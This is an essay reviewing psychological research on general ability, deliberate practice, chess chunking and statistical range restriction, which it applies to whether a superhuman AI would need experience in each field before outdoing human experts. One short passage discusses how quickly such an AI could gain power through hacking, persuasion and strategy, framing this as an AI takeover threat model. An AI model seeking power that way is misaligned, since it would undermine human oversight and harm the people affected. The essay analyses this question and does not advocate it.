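# Domain experience and general intelligence as predictors of elite human expertise, and what follows for superhuman AI

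## General ability, domain experience and the question about AI

Psychologists who study expertise try to explain why some people become far better than others at chess, surgery, physics or management. Part of the explanation must be what a person has learned about the field, and part may be general mental ability, which IQ tests estimate. Studies of skilled performers have often suggested that general ability matters less than one might expect. In *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) cite a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies of chess and found that reasoning ability correlated fairly clearly with skill among unranked players but only weakly among ranked ones. According to Sotala's summary in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Anders Ericsson, the psychologist best known for research on practice, held the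 stronger view that general intelligence eventually stops mattering in some fields because experts can rely on specialised mental representations in every situation.

Some writers conclude from findings like these that a superhumanly intelligent AI would still have to gain experience in each field before it could outdo human specialists. They reason that among the best people in a field, intelligence tests predict little of the difference in performance, while experience in the field predicts much of it. Whether their conclusion follows depends largely on what "predict" means here and on what researchers have measured.

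### The terms and their measures

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. General ability, or g, is what a person's scores on different tests have in common. IQ tests such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale estimate it. Their scores are scaled to average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Much of the research on jobs instead uses the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a US military test of arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, vocabulary and reading. Other researchers measure narrower capacities such as working memory or processing speed. Scores on all these tests correlate positively, sometimes almost perfectly after a correction for measurement error.

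Fluid reasoning is the part of general ability that people use on unfamiliar problems, which they can't solve from what they already know. A common test of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the abstract figure that completes a pattern.

General ability is only partly inborn. Hambrick and colleagues put the heritability of such measures at around 50 percent, which leaves about half of the differences between people to the environment. Ability is also tied to experience. The definition they use, by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, includes learning quickly and learning from experience, so IQ tests are partly meant to measure how much a person gets out of a given amount of experience.

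Domain experience is time spent acting in one field and learning from the results. It counts as practice when the aim is to improve. Researchers measure it by counting years in a job or flight hours, or by asking musicians and athletes to estimate their lifetime hours of practice. They disagree about which hours to include. Ericsson's term "deliberate practice" covers only practice designed to improve specific weaknesses, with feedback. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* argues that the first meta-analysis on the subject used a looser description, and so pooled 88 studies of activities that one could merely interpret as deliberate practice.

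Domain knowledge is what a person knows about a field, however they learned it, and researchers usually test it with questions on the field's content. It differs from experience because a person can learn little from ten years of routine work, or a lot from a good textbook. In one study that Hambrick and colleagues review, 428 people, including physicians and trainers, judged the risk of a knee-ligament injury. Knowledge of the injury predicted their performance well, while two measures of cognitive ability had no significant effect.

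In this research, expertise means measured performance on the field's own tasks, because a good reputation doesn't guarantee skill. Chess has the clearest measure, the Elo system, which rates players by their results against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about three quarters of the points in their games. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a beginner at around 1000, a strong club player at 1800, the highest human rating ever (Magnus Carlsen's) at 2882 and the best chess programs above 3600.

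Few other fields have a comparable measure. Researchers who study scientists count citations, patents or awards. Those who study employees use supervisors' ratings or sample tasks, and those who study athletes may only record whether someone competes at national or Olympic level. Elite expertise is performance near the top of such a scale, but published comparisons often set a much lower threshold. For example, the chess meta-analysis classed players as "ranked" if they had an Elo rating, which even club players can have.

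### What a correlation of 0.3 means

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. For example, five trainees might score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an aptitude test and later score 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3, in the same order, on a test of the job. To find r, we subtract the average, which is 3 on both tests, from every score, multiply each trainee's two differences together, and add up the five products. The sum is 3. It would have been 10 if the job scores had matched the aptitude scores exactly, so r is 3/10, or 0.3. Someone looking at these five people would hardly notice a pattern, because the trainee with the best aptitude score came third on the job test, and the one with the worst aptitude score did better on the job than the one with the middle score.

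In a large group, r also yields a forecast. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, then

$$\text{expected } z_{\text{performance}} = r \times z_{\text{ability}}$$

where z is a person's distance from the average in standard deviations. Take two people from a group as varied as the general population, one with an IQ of 115 and one with an IQ of 100. They differ by one standard deviation in ability. At r = 0.3, the forecast puts the first person 0.3 standard deviations ahead in performance, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Individuals scatter widely around the forecast, so the person with the higher IQ will turn out to be the better performer about 59 times in 100, where a coin toss would give 50. The same arithmetic for other correlations:

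| r | Expected lead from 15 more IQ points | Chance that the higher scorer performs better | Variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 standard deviations | 53% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 standard deviations | 59% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 standard deviations | 66% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 standard deviations | 76% | 49% |

The size of the gap in ability matters as much as the correlation. Two people 45 IQ points apart differ by three standard deviations. If IQ and performance correlate at r = 0.3, the higher scorer would perform better about 75% of the time, provided the relationship is linear over that range.

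The last column gives r², the share of the variance in performance that the straight-line forecast accounts for, because much of the literature reports its results that way. Variance is a measure of how much people differ. A correlation of 0.3 "explains 9 percent of the variance", which sounds negligible. Hambrick and colleagues argue that r, not r², shows how useful a test is for prediction, and illustrate this with a table of the kind Taylor and Russell published in 1939. Suppose 20 percent of applicants would succeed in a job, and the employer hires only the top-scoring tenth on a test that correlates 0.3 with success. Then 37 percent of those hired succeed, nearly double the rate from hiring at random. If the employer hires nine applicants in ten, even a superb test with r = 0.8 raises the rate only to 22 percent.

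A correlation that predicts little about one individual can still matter over many decisions. A trait can also have a large effect on performance even when it predicts little about who performs best. Airline pilots all have good eyesight, so eyesight predicts almost nothing about which of them fly best, but they still need it to do the job. Ability can likewise correlate weakly with performance when the people in a study barely differ in it, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Noisy measurement also lowers correlations, and researchers on expertise seldom correct for it.

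Ability can also affect performance indirectly, through job knowledge. One analysis of military data found a correlation of 0.46 between scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test and job knowledge. A natural reading is that ability helps people learn, and what they learn improves their work. If so, comparing only people of equal knowledge removes most of ability's effect.

Musically trained people have higher IQs on average than untrained people, but this doesn't show that intelligence makes anyone a better musician. Brighter children may be more likely to start lessons, struggling pupils may be more likely to quit, or the lessons may raise IQ scores.

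### Three separate claims

*Ability predicts less at the top.* Establishing this requires showing that ability correlates less with skill among experts than among less skilled people, not just that the correlation among experts is low. The difference must also be one that chance would not easily produce, which is hard to show with small samples. In one study of surgeons on a simulated task, spatial ability correlated 0.39 with skill in the 48 with little experience and 0.02 in the 45 with a lot, but the difference between the two correlations narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067).

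A better design tests whether the effect of ability shrinks steadily as knowledge grows. In a study of 67 people who mapped the bedrock of an area, spatial ability predicted the accuracy of their maps only among those who knew less geology. Among pilots who had to recall and understand air traffic control commands, ability helped about equally at all levels of expertise. Hambrick and colleagues tallied 15 such studies across games, music, surgery, aviation and geology. Three found evidence of a decline, ten did not, and two were mixed or unclear. They rightly conclude little from this tally, because failing to detect a decline in 50 or 100 people is weak evidence that there is none.

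Measures specific to a field usually predict performance better than general ability does. People go from this finding to the stronger, much less well supported claim that experience predicts more among top performers. In a study of 57 pianists, deliberate practice accounted for 45 percent of the variance in sight-reading, and working memory added 7.4 percent. Practice was by far the stronger predictor, but this doesn't show that its advantage grows among the best.

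However, *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* cites a meta-analysis in which accumulated practice helped explain differences among athletes up to state or provincial level, but did not reliably separate national, international and Olympic competitors. Ericsson's 1993 study of violinists did find differences in practice among three groups of experts, with an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.70. The average correlation across studies of music is 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.56), so the violinist result looks like an outlier.

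How much practice explains across all skill levels is a separate dispute. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, estimate that it explains about one third of the reliable variance in chess and music. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* compares five meta-analyses and finds that practice usually leaves more variance unexplained than explained. In contrast, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* reports a reanalysis by Ericsson and Harwell that kept only studies meeting stricter criteria. After correction for measurement error, practice accounted for more than half of the variance. The estimates are closer than the percentages suggest, since a third of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 and half to about 0.71.

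*Experience is indispensable at any level of ability.* No correlation among experts can settle this, because all of them have a great deal of experience. The question is what would happen to someone who had none. If hours of training do not separate Olympic athletes from merely national ones, it hardly follows that an athlete could reach the Olympics without training. (Anyone who accepts this about training should be slow to infer from a low correlation among experts that ability is dispensable.)

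Accounts of how skill forms support the claim that experience is indispensable. Sotala cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold that skilled intuition requires prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. But Sotala also points to child prodigies who perform like adult professionals before adolescence, without time for comparable training. Experience could therefore be necessary for everyone, with the amount needed falling as ability rises.

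### From people to AI

The argument about AI extends these claims to superhuman general AI, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in reasoning and learning across nearly all fields. If mastery of a field consists mainly of knowledge that people gain by acting in it, and if this is due to how fields work rather than how human brains work, then such a system would begin each new field with superb reasoning but without the specialist's knowledge. It would have to learn by trial and error in hacking, then in persuasion, then in strategy or technological research. These fields are power-relevant, meaning that great skill in them can bring influence over the world, so a need for slow experience in each would limit how quickly the system could turn its intelligence into power. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, as Sotala reports him, argues that knowledge requires interaction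 with the world and interaction takes time, so an AI would have to learn over an extended period. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, express a related doubt about whether an AI could take over the world by superior strategy.

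## How practice builds expert skill, and when it fails to

A beginner at chess or firefighting works out each decision from a few general rules. This is slow and often goes wrong, because beginners don't yet know which details matter. With practice they store patterns from the situations they have met and remember what worked. When an expert recognises such a situation again, a good action comes to mind without much deliberation. Experience therefore partly replaces reasoning with memory, so general ability might matter less as people gain skill.

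### From reasoning to recognition

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. Masters did not search further ahead or consider more moves. De Groot also found a large difference in memory. After seeing a position for five seconds, a master could rebuild it almost perfectly, while players below master level did much worse.

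In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces on the board. The experimenters made the others by scattering the pieces from real positions at random. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then put as many pieces as he could remember on an empty board. On the real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On the random boards, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. The master's better memory was therefore specific to chess positions that make sense.

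Chase and Simon explained this with chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern that an expert perceives and remembers as one unit, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Masters, like everyone else, can keep only a few items in short-term memory, but their items are larger. Five chunks of four or five pieces each cover 20 to 25 pieces. On this account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which gives access to the details in long-term memory.

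Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying positions that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. When players placed several pieces after a single glance, the placements were usually less than two seconds apart. Longer gaps tended to come with another look at the board. Chase and Simon therefore treated a two-second pause as the boundary between chunks in both the copying task and the memory test.

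The master was probably not just remembering famous games. He recognised four of another nine positions from master games within a second, but recalled those only slightly better than the other five (83 versus 79 percent of the pieces). He complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" and about those taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces.

One master is weak evidence for a theory, and this one had not been playing much. Later experiments also qualify the result for random boards. Strong players recall random positions somewhat better than weak ones, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Other work supports the main idea. Computer simulations suggest that a master has stored around 50,000 chunks. Masters recall a position less well when it is shown as a mirror image, which suggests that their knowledge is very specific, with each chunk tied to particular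 squares. Models of chunking commonly assume that storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so storing 50,000 would take only about 110 hours. Masters train for thousands of hours, and presumably spend most of that time seeing the patterns often enough and learning which moves suit them.

The original chunking theory underestimated how much experts could remember. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. If short-term memory holds about seven chunks of up to five pieces, nobody should recall more than about 35 pieces. Players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces as the number of boards rose, but experts still recalled more than the theory allowed. In other experiments, players did a distracting task before answering, and the results indicated that some of the information had already reached long-term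 memory.

Gobet and Simon proposed that chunks a player meets very often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the usual arrangement of pieces after a certain opening, and slots for details that vary from game to game. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, so an expert can store a new position in long-term memory almost at once by noting how it differs from a known type. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* adds that templates should also help players look ahead. A player can think in terms of types of position as well as single moves, and can use the template to restore details that fade from the imagined board. In this theory, better patterns therefore help players reason further ahead.

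The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who have less time to decide than chess players do, such as firefighters, and called his account the recognition-primed decision model. As Sotala describes it, an experienced commander who recognises a typical garage fire already knows what to aim for, what to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond, so the commander doesn't need to list and compare options. If the situation is unfamiliar, the commander imagines how it might have arisen and what a given action would do. That also takes experience, since someone who has never used a rescue harness can't easily foresee which way of attaching it would hurt the wearer.

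In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but this had little effect. He sensed that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview, he recalled that the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for a fire that hot. His experience had given him expectations about kitchen fires, and he noticed that this one violated them before he could say how. A story reconstructed afterwards can't prove how he made the decision, and false alarms of this kind are less memorable, but the account fits the chess experiments well.

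### Does knowledge make general ability unnecessary?

If recognition replaces reasoning, tests of reasoning should predict less about performance as people practise. In 1988 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman worked out when this should happen by dividing the learning of a skill into three phases and connecting each with a different ability. At first, learners have to understand the task and keep its rules in mind, which takes a lot of attention, and general ability matters most. Once they know what to do, they become faster and make fewer errors. In this phase perceptual speed matters more, meaning how quickly someone can compare simple symbols or spot a difference. Finally the skill becomes automatic, and psychomotor speed, or how fast the person can respond and move, limits performance.

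When learning to type, for example, a beginner thinks about where each letter is, an intermediate typist mostly needs to see the text and find the keys quickly, and a fast typist is limited by how fast she can move her fingers.

Ackerman expected people to go through all three phases only if the task is consistent, meaning that the same signals always call for the same responses, as when typing on a keyboard whose keys stay in place. On tasks whose demands keep changing, people can't make their responses automatic, so general ability should keep mattering however long they practise. Hambrick and colleagues point to laboratory experiments by Edwin Fleishman in which general abilities became less important as people practised tasks of perception and movement. Evidence from real jobs gives Ackerman's account only mixed support, but most jobs combine both kinds of task. A surgeon may tie knots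 automatically and still have to think hard when a patient's anatomy is unusual. Hacking and military strategy involve opponents who adapt, so on Ackerman's account general ability is unlikely to stop mattering in those fields.

Other researchers have put the question in terms of what people know. According to the bypass hypothesis (its usual name is the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis), knowledge of a field lets experts get around the limits of their general ability. A player with thousands of templates might not need a large working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. The rival view is that ability and knowledge simply add up, so that the more able of two equally knowledgeable experts still has an advantage. One equation covers both:

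$$\text{performance} = a \times \text{ability} + b \times \text{knowledge} + c \times (\text{ability} \times \text{knowledge})$$

If we measure ability, knowledge and performance in standard deviations from the average, one extra standard deviation of ability improves performance by a + c × knowledge. The coefficient c is zero on the additive view and negative on the bypass hypothesis. Suppose a is 0.3 and c is −0.1. An extra standard deviation of ability then improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations for a person of average knowledge, but by only 0.1 for someone whose knowledge is two standard deviations above average. If c were zero, both would improve by 0.3. Researchers call the c × knowledge term an interaction, and most tests of the bypass hypothesis check whether it differs from zero.

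Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick ran such a test in 2010, in the study of pianists mentioned earlier. They measured sight-reading, which means playing from a score without having rehearsed it, so every piece is a new problem. Practice was the best predictor of sight-reading skill, but pianists with better working memories also did somewhat better. Working memory was almost unrelated to how much the pianists had practised, so extra practice can't explain that advantage. The interaction between practice and working memory was not significant, so as far as Meinz and Hambrick could tell, working memory helped pianists who had practised a great deal about as much as it helped the others.

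Working memory explained an additional 7.4 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. Reinhard Kopiez and Ji In Lee found a correlation of 0.26 between working memory and sight-reading in 52 piano students at a music university, whose skill varied less than that of Meinz and Hambrick's pianists. That result just missed statistical significance, but it is almost exactly what we would expect if working memory mattered as much at a higher level of training. Perceptual speed correlated clearly with sight-reading among the students but added nothing among Meinz and Hambrick's pianists. Fluid reasoning correlated only 0.12 with the students' sight-reading.

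Meinz, Hambrick and others later tested 155 students on components of poker skill, such as judging the value of a hand. Poker knowledge explained about 36 percent of the variance in performance, and working memory explained about 7 percent more. Again, there was no interaction between the two.

The bypass hypothesis has more support in aviation. In 2003, Young Woo Sohn and Stephanie Doane tested how well 25 novice and 25 expert pilots kept track of a flight situation. They also measured how skilfully the pilots used long-term memory for flight information, which is much the same ability that templates are supposed to give chess players. Working memory predicted performance only among pilots who scored low on this skill. In a second study by the same researchers, one measure of working memory correlated 0.52 with performance among novices and 0.10 among experts, but with about 25 pilots in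 each group, chance could easily produce a difference that large. A larger study by another team, with 97 pilots, found a correlation of 0.76 between working memory and performance on a communication task, and no sign that expertise changed it.

Samples of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the music and poker results don't support the strong claim that general ability stops mattering once people know enough. In the cases that do support the hypothesis, the experts had a particular memory skill that did the same job as working memory. If that pattern holds generally, knowledge would make up for only some limits of ability, and only in some tasks.

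### The violinists and the share that practice explains

In 1993, Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer went much further than the bypass hypothesis, arguing that practice accounts for nearly everything that distinguishes expert performers. *Toward a multifactorial model of expertise* (Hambrick, 2018) quotes them as writing "we reject any important role for innate ability". They made exceptions for height and body size, and allowed that genes might affect how willing people are to practise.

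Their main evidence came from 30 violin students in West Berlin. Professors at the city's music academy nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of these took part as the "best" group. Another ten were good violinists from the same department, and ten more were training as music teachers in a department with lower admission standards. All 30 estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By these estimates, the best group had practised the most in total by age 18 and the future teachers the least.

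Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland and published the results in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*. The original interviewers may have known which group each student belonged to, which could have influenced the answers. Macnamara and Maitra kept that information from their interviewers and did not tell the students what the study was about.

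| Hours of practice alone by age 18 (average) | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Least accomplished group | 3,420 | 4,558 |
| Variance explained by group | 48% | 26% |

In Cleveland, the least accomplished students had again practised far less than the others. But the best violinists had practised somewhat less on average than the good ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Individual totals varied widely. One of the best violinists had accumulated 3,978 hours by age 18, less than the average of the weakest group, and one of the good violinists had accumulated more than 21,000. These totals are hard to reconcile with the strong claim by Ericsson and his co-authors that people with less practice could not catch up with the best individuals, provided the best had started earlier and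 kept practising as much as they could sustain.

Both studies have weaknesses. Few people can say accurately how much they practised at age nine. When the Berlin students kept diaries for a week, they recorded about five hours less practice than they had estimated for a typical week. A group of 13 is also small. Even the Berlin result would not show that practice caused the difference in skill, because talented children may enjoy practising more or get more encouragement to do it. The Berlin team acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to test this.

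Some of Ericsson's later descriptions of deliberate practice require a teacher to design the exercises, and others let performers design their own. Macnamara and Maitra therefore asked separately about practice that a teacher had designed. It explained 23 percent of the variance, slightly less than practising alone did, and the best violinists had again done no more of it than the good ones. The violinists considered it a little less useful than practising alone. So counting only teacher-designed practice would not have reproduced the original result in this sample.

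A broader meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Frederick Oswald in 2014 covered five fields. Practice explained roughly a quarter of the variance in performance in games, a little over a fifth in music and about a fifth in sports, but only 4 or 5 percent in education and 1 percent or less in the professions. Ericsson's side objects that many of the pooled studies did not measure deliberate practice. This objection is strongest for the professions, where people seldom rehearse their work and performance is hard to measure.

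The figure for the professions means that professionals who had put in more hours of training were hardly better than those who had put in fewer. As with the Olympic athletes mentioned earlier, it doesn't mean that people could do without training. But it does count against the view that experience sets top professionals apart.

Ericsson (2019) replied to the critics that genes need not account for the variance that hours of practice leave unexplained. He argued that, apart from the effects of height and body size, genetic studies have so far explained very little of the difference in expert performance. He wanted researchers to measure the quality of practice, including concentration and problem solving, as well as its duration. He is right that the unexplained variance is not simply talent, since it also includes measurement error and the effects of teaching quality and luck. But if one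 person gains more than another from an hour of practice, some of the difference may come from general ability.

The 2014 meta-analysis also found, as Sotala points out, that practice explained more of the variation in performance when an activity was more predictable. A runner knows in advance what a race will involve, whereas a pilot in an emergency may face a combination of faults that no one has rehearsed. This finding agrees with Ackerman's point about consistent tasks, and it may partly explain why practice counts for so much in games and so little in the professions.

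### Fields in which experience teaches little

In some occupations, experienced people are hardly better than novices. In a 1992 list that Sotala reproduces, the psychologist James Shanteau compiled professions that researchers agreed performed well or poorly. Those that performed well included chess masters, test pilots, accountants, mathematicians, physicists, astronomers, weather forecasters, insurance risk analysts, photo interpreters, and judges of livestock, soil and grain. Those that performed poorly included stock brokers, intelligence analysts, court judges, parole officers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, counsellors, behavioural researchers, astrologers, and people who select students or employees or interpret lie detector tests.

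Most professions in the second group have to judge what individual people are like or what they will do. Most in the first group deal with physical things, numbers or a game with fixed rules. (Insurance analysts predict human behaviour, but for thousands of customers at a time.) Intelligence is unlikely to explain the division, since psychiatrists and judges also go through long and selective training.

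Shanteau's explanation was largely about feedback. Weather forecasters do the same task every day, use the same criteria and soon learn whether they were right. They can also go back over their data to see what they missed. An intelligence analyst may get a different kind of question every time, so it is unclear which lessons carry over from the last one, and often nobody finds out whether the answer was correct. A person can spend thirty years in such a job and become very confident without having tested many of the patterns they rely on.

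Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in 2009 from opposite starting points. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, including those of experts, while Klein admired the intuition of people like the fire lieutenant. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when two conditions are met. First, the field must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues that people can identify and later events, or between those cues and the results of possible actions. Second, people need prolonged practice with rapid and clear feedback to learn these relationships.

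Kahneman and Klein consider the validity of medicine and firefighting fairly high, and that of long-term political forecasting and predicting the price of individual stocks practically zero. Practice can't teach a person patterns that don't exist. A field can still have high validity when its outcomes are uncertain, as they say of poker and warfare, where good decisions reliably raise the chances of success even though those decisions often fail.

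Uncertainty of this kind slows learning from experience. Suppose a decision succeeds half the time, and a better one succeeds 80 percent of the time. Someone who learns only by counting successes needs about a dozen attempts before the better rate stands out from chance by two standard errors, the usual rule of thumb. If the better decision succeeds only 55 percent of the time, they need about 400. A poker player can play 400 hands in a few days, but no general fights 400 battles, so generals also have to learn from history, exercises and theory, and to reason about why a plan worked.

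If a field has no reliable patterns, nobody can become an expert in it, however intelligent or experienced. If the patterns exist but feedback is scarce or noisy, people who learn more from each case have an advantage. Kahneman and Klein allowed for differences in talent, writing that, given valid cues and good feedback, skilled intuition will eventually develop "in individuals of sufficient talent".

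## Why ability can seem to matter less among the best

Height is a great advantage in basketball, yet Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, cite studies of professional players in which height had a trivial or even negative correlation with performance. Height presumably still helps professionals, but teams sign short players only if they are exceptional in some other way, so the short players who make it into the league are about as good as the tall ones. A similar process could hide the effect of general ability among experts.

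### How selection shrinks a correlation

Range restriction, the weakening of a correlation among people who differ little, also occurs when researchers select people by skill. Suppose ability and skill correlate at r in the population, and researchers study only people above a certain level of skill. If u is the standard deviation of skill in that group divided by its standard deviation in the population, the correlation within the group is

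$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives an equivalent formula for selection on a test score. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* points out that the same correction works when selection is on performance.

The formula comes from splitting each person's ability into a part that rises with skill and a remainder unrelated to skill. In the population, the first part accounts for r² of the variance in ability and the remainder for 1 − r². If we study only skilled people, the variance of the first part shrinks to u²r², while that of the remainder stays the same. They still differ in ability, but those differences have much less to do with skill.

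The formula assumes that average ability rises in a straight line with skill, and that the spread of ability around this line is the same at every skill level. It also assumes that researchers select people on skill itself, not on something loosely related to it, such as fame. Real data can come close to meeting these assumptions. In an example from *Direct Selection*, scores on two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlated 0.66. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, u was 0.51. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 in this group, and the actual correlation was 0.43.

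For an example closer to expertise, take r = 0.32. This is the average correlation between fluid reasoning and skill that Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, found among unranked players, and we can pretend that it holds for a whole population. Researchers then study only the top 1 percent in skill. If skill follows a bell curve, this group begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average, its members average 2.67, and the standard deviation among them is only 0.31 of the population's. So u is 0.31, and

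$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{0.31 \times 0.32}{\sqrt{1 - 0.32^2 + 0.31^2 \times 0.32^2}} = \frac{0.099}{\sqrt{0.898 + 0.010}} = \frac{0.099}{0.953} \approx 0.10$$

Ability explains about 10 percent of the variance in skill in the population and about 1 percent in this elite group. Yet the group's average ability is 0.32 × 2.67 = 0.85 standard deviations above the population's, or about 13 IQ points. On the same assumptions, about 3.8 percent of people with an IQ of 130 reach the top 1 percent in skill, compared with 0.7 percent of people with an IQ of 100, a fivefold difference that data on the elite group alone would not show.

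| Group studied | u | Correlation within the group | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.32 | 100 |
| Top half in skill | 0.60 | 0.20 | 104 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.41 | 0.14 | 108 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.31 | 0.10 | 113 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.26 | 0.09 | 116 |

The correlation falls fastest at the start. Studying only the better half of the players already removes more than a third of it.

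A normal spread of IQ doesn't show that a sample is free of range restriction. Among the top 1 percent by skill, the standard deviation of IQ is still about 14.3 points, close to the usual 15, because selecting for skill narrows the range of skill much more than the range of IQ. The players in five chess studies that Burgoyne and colleagues reviewed had an average IQ of 120.5 and a standard deviation of 14.8, but their range of skill could still have been restricted.

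Small samples also make a real correlation harder to detect. If a study of 90 elite performers finds a correlation of 0.10, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.30. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.10 from zero, researchers would need about 780 people, and few fields have that many elite performers who are willing to take an IQ test. We should therefore expect many studies of experts to report "no significant relationship" even if ability matters as much among experts as among other people.

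### Fields that select on ability

Medical schools, armies and many employers select people partly on tests of ability, before anyone knows how well they will perform. This also lowers the correlation between test scores and performance, but its effect differs from that of selecting on performance itself. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, generated 5,000 artificial cases in which a test and performance correlated 0.60. When they kept only the half with the highest test scores, the correlation fell to 0.40, but each additional point on the test still predicted the same gain in performance. When they instead kept the half with the highest performance, the correlation fell to 0.41 and each additional point predicted a smaller gain.

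Selection can even reverse which of two measures better predicts performance. In another of their examples, one measure correlates 0.50 with performance and a second correlates 0.45, and an organisation selects people on the first. If it admits the top 70 percent, the first measure is still slightly better among those admitted (0.38 against 0.37). If it admits only the top 5 percent, the second measure looks clearly better (0.30 against 0.21).

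If a profession admits people on exams that measure ability, and a psychologist then finds that experience predicts its members' performance better than ability does, the result may be due more to selection by the exams than to the demands of the work. Ability could have been the better predictor among the applicants.

### How selection sets ability against practice

Studying only skilled people also distorts the relationship between the causes of skill. This is an example of collider bias, a false or distorted association between two causes that arises when researchers study only cases selected on their common effect, called a collider. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) illustrates it with professional athletes. Attacking and defending skill may be unrelated in general, but a player who is poor at one must be very good at the other to turn professional,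 so professionals who are better at one tend to be worse at the other.

Ability and practice can appear to conflict in the same way. Suppose they are independent in the population, and each correlates 0.5 with skill. We again study the top 1 percent in skill, which removes 1 − u² = 90.3 percent of the variance in skill. The covariance of ability and practice (their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations) starts at zero and falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.903. The variance of each starts at 1 and falls by 0.5² × 0.903. The correlation within the group is therefore

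$$r_{\text{ability, practice}} = \frac{0 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.903}{1 - 0.5^2 \times 0.903} = \frac{-0.226}{0.774} \approx -0.29$$

This group has an average IQ of 120, and its typical member has practised more than about 90 percent of the population. Within the group, people with lower IQs tend to have practised more. Ability had no influence on how much anyone practised in this example, but a researcher might infer from the pattern that the less able worked harder to catch up, or that the brightest got lazy.

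The correlation between practice and skill also shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.18, exactly as much as the correlation between ability and skill. So if hours of practice don't distinguish Olympic athletes from national-level ones, selection may be part of the reason. Selecting people for skill makes anything that helped them become skilled appear to matter less, and it doesn't generally make experience look more important than ability.

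Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, found an effect of this kind in Belgian admissions to medical and dental school. The schools selected on a total score that included tests of cognitive ability and science knowledge, and about 30 percent of applicants passed. Among 1,787 students who had passed, the two tests correlated only 0.13. Correcting for this selection raised the estimate to 0.46 for all applicants. The researchers also simulated selecting the top half on the sum of two unrelated predictors, which produced a correlation of −0.47 between them. This correlation is stronger than the one in our example because the two predictors fully determined the total, whereas ability and practice explain only half the variance in skill, with luck, teaching and other causes explaining the rest.

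*The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that the distortion is stronger in the middle ranks than at the very top. Second-division teams lose players who are both tall and fast to the first division, but first-division teams have no higher division to lose them to. This is right, but it makes little difference with our numbers. Ability and practice would correlate at −0.33 instead of −0.29 in a group of people with exactly equal skill.

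Selection can also affect research on how careers develop. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint using simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics, shows that selection alone can make early advantages seem to weaken or reverse among world-class adults. Michel Nivard, quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias* (2025), makes this objection to *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025). Showing that selection can produce this pattern doesn't prove that it is the only cause in any particular field.

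### Ways in which the effect could really weaken

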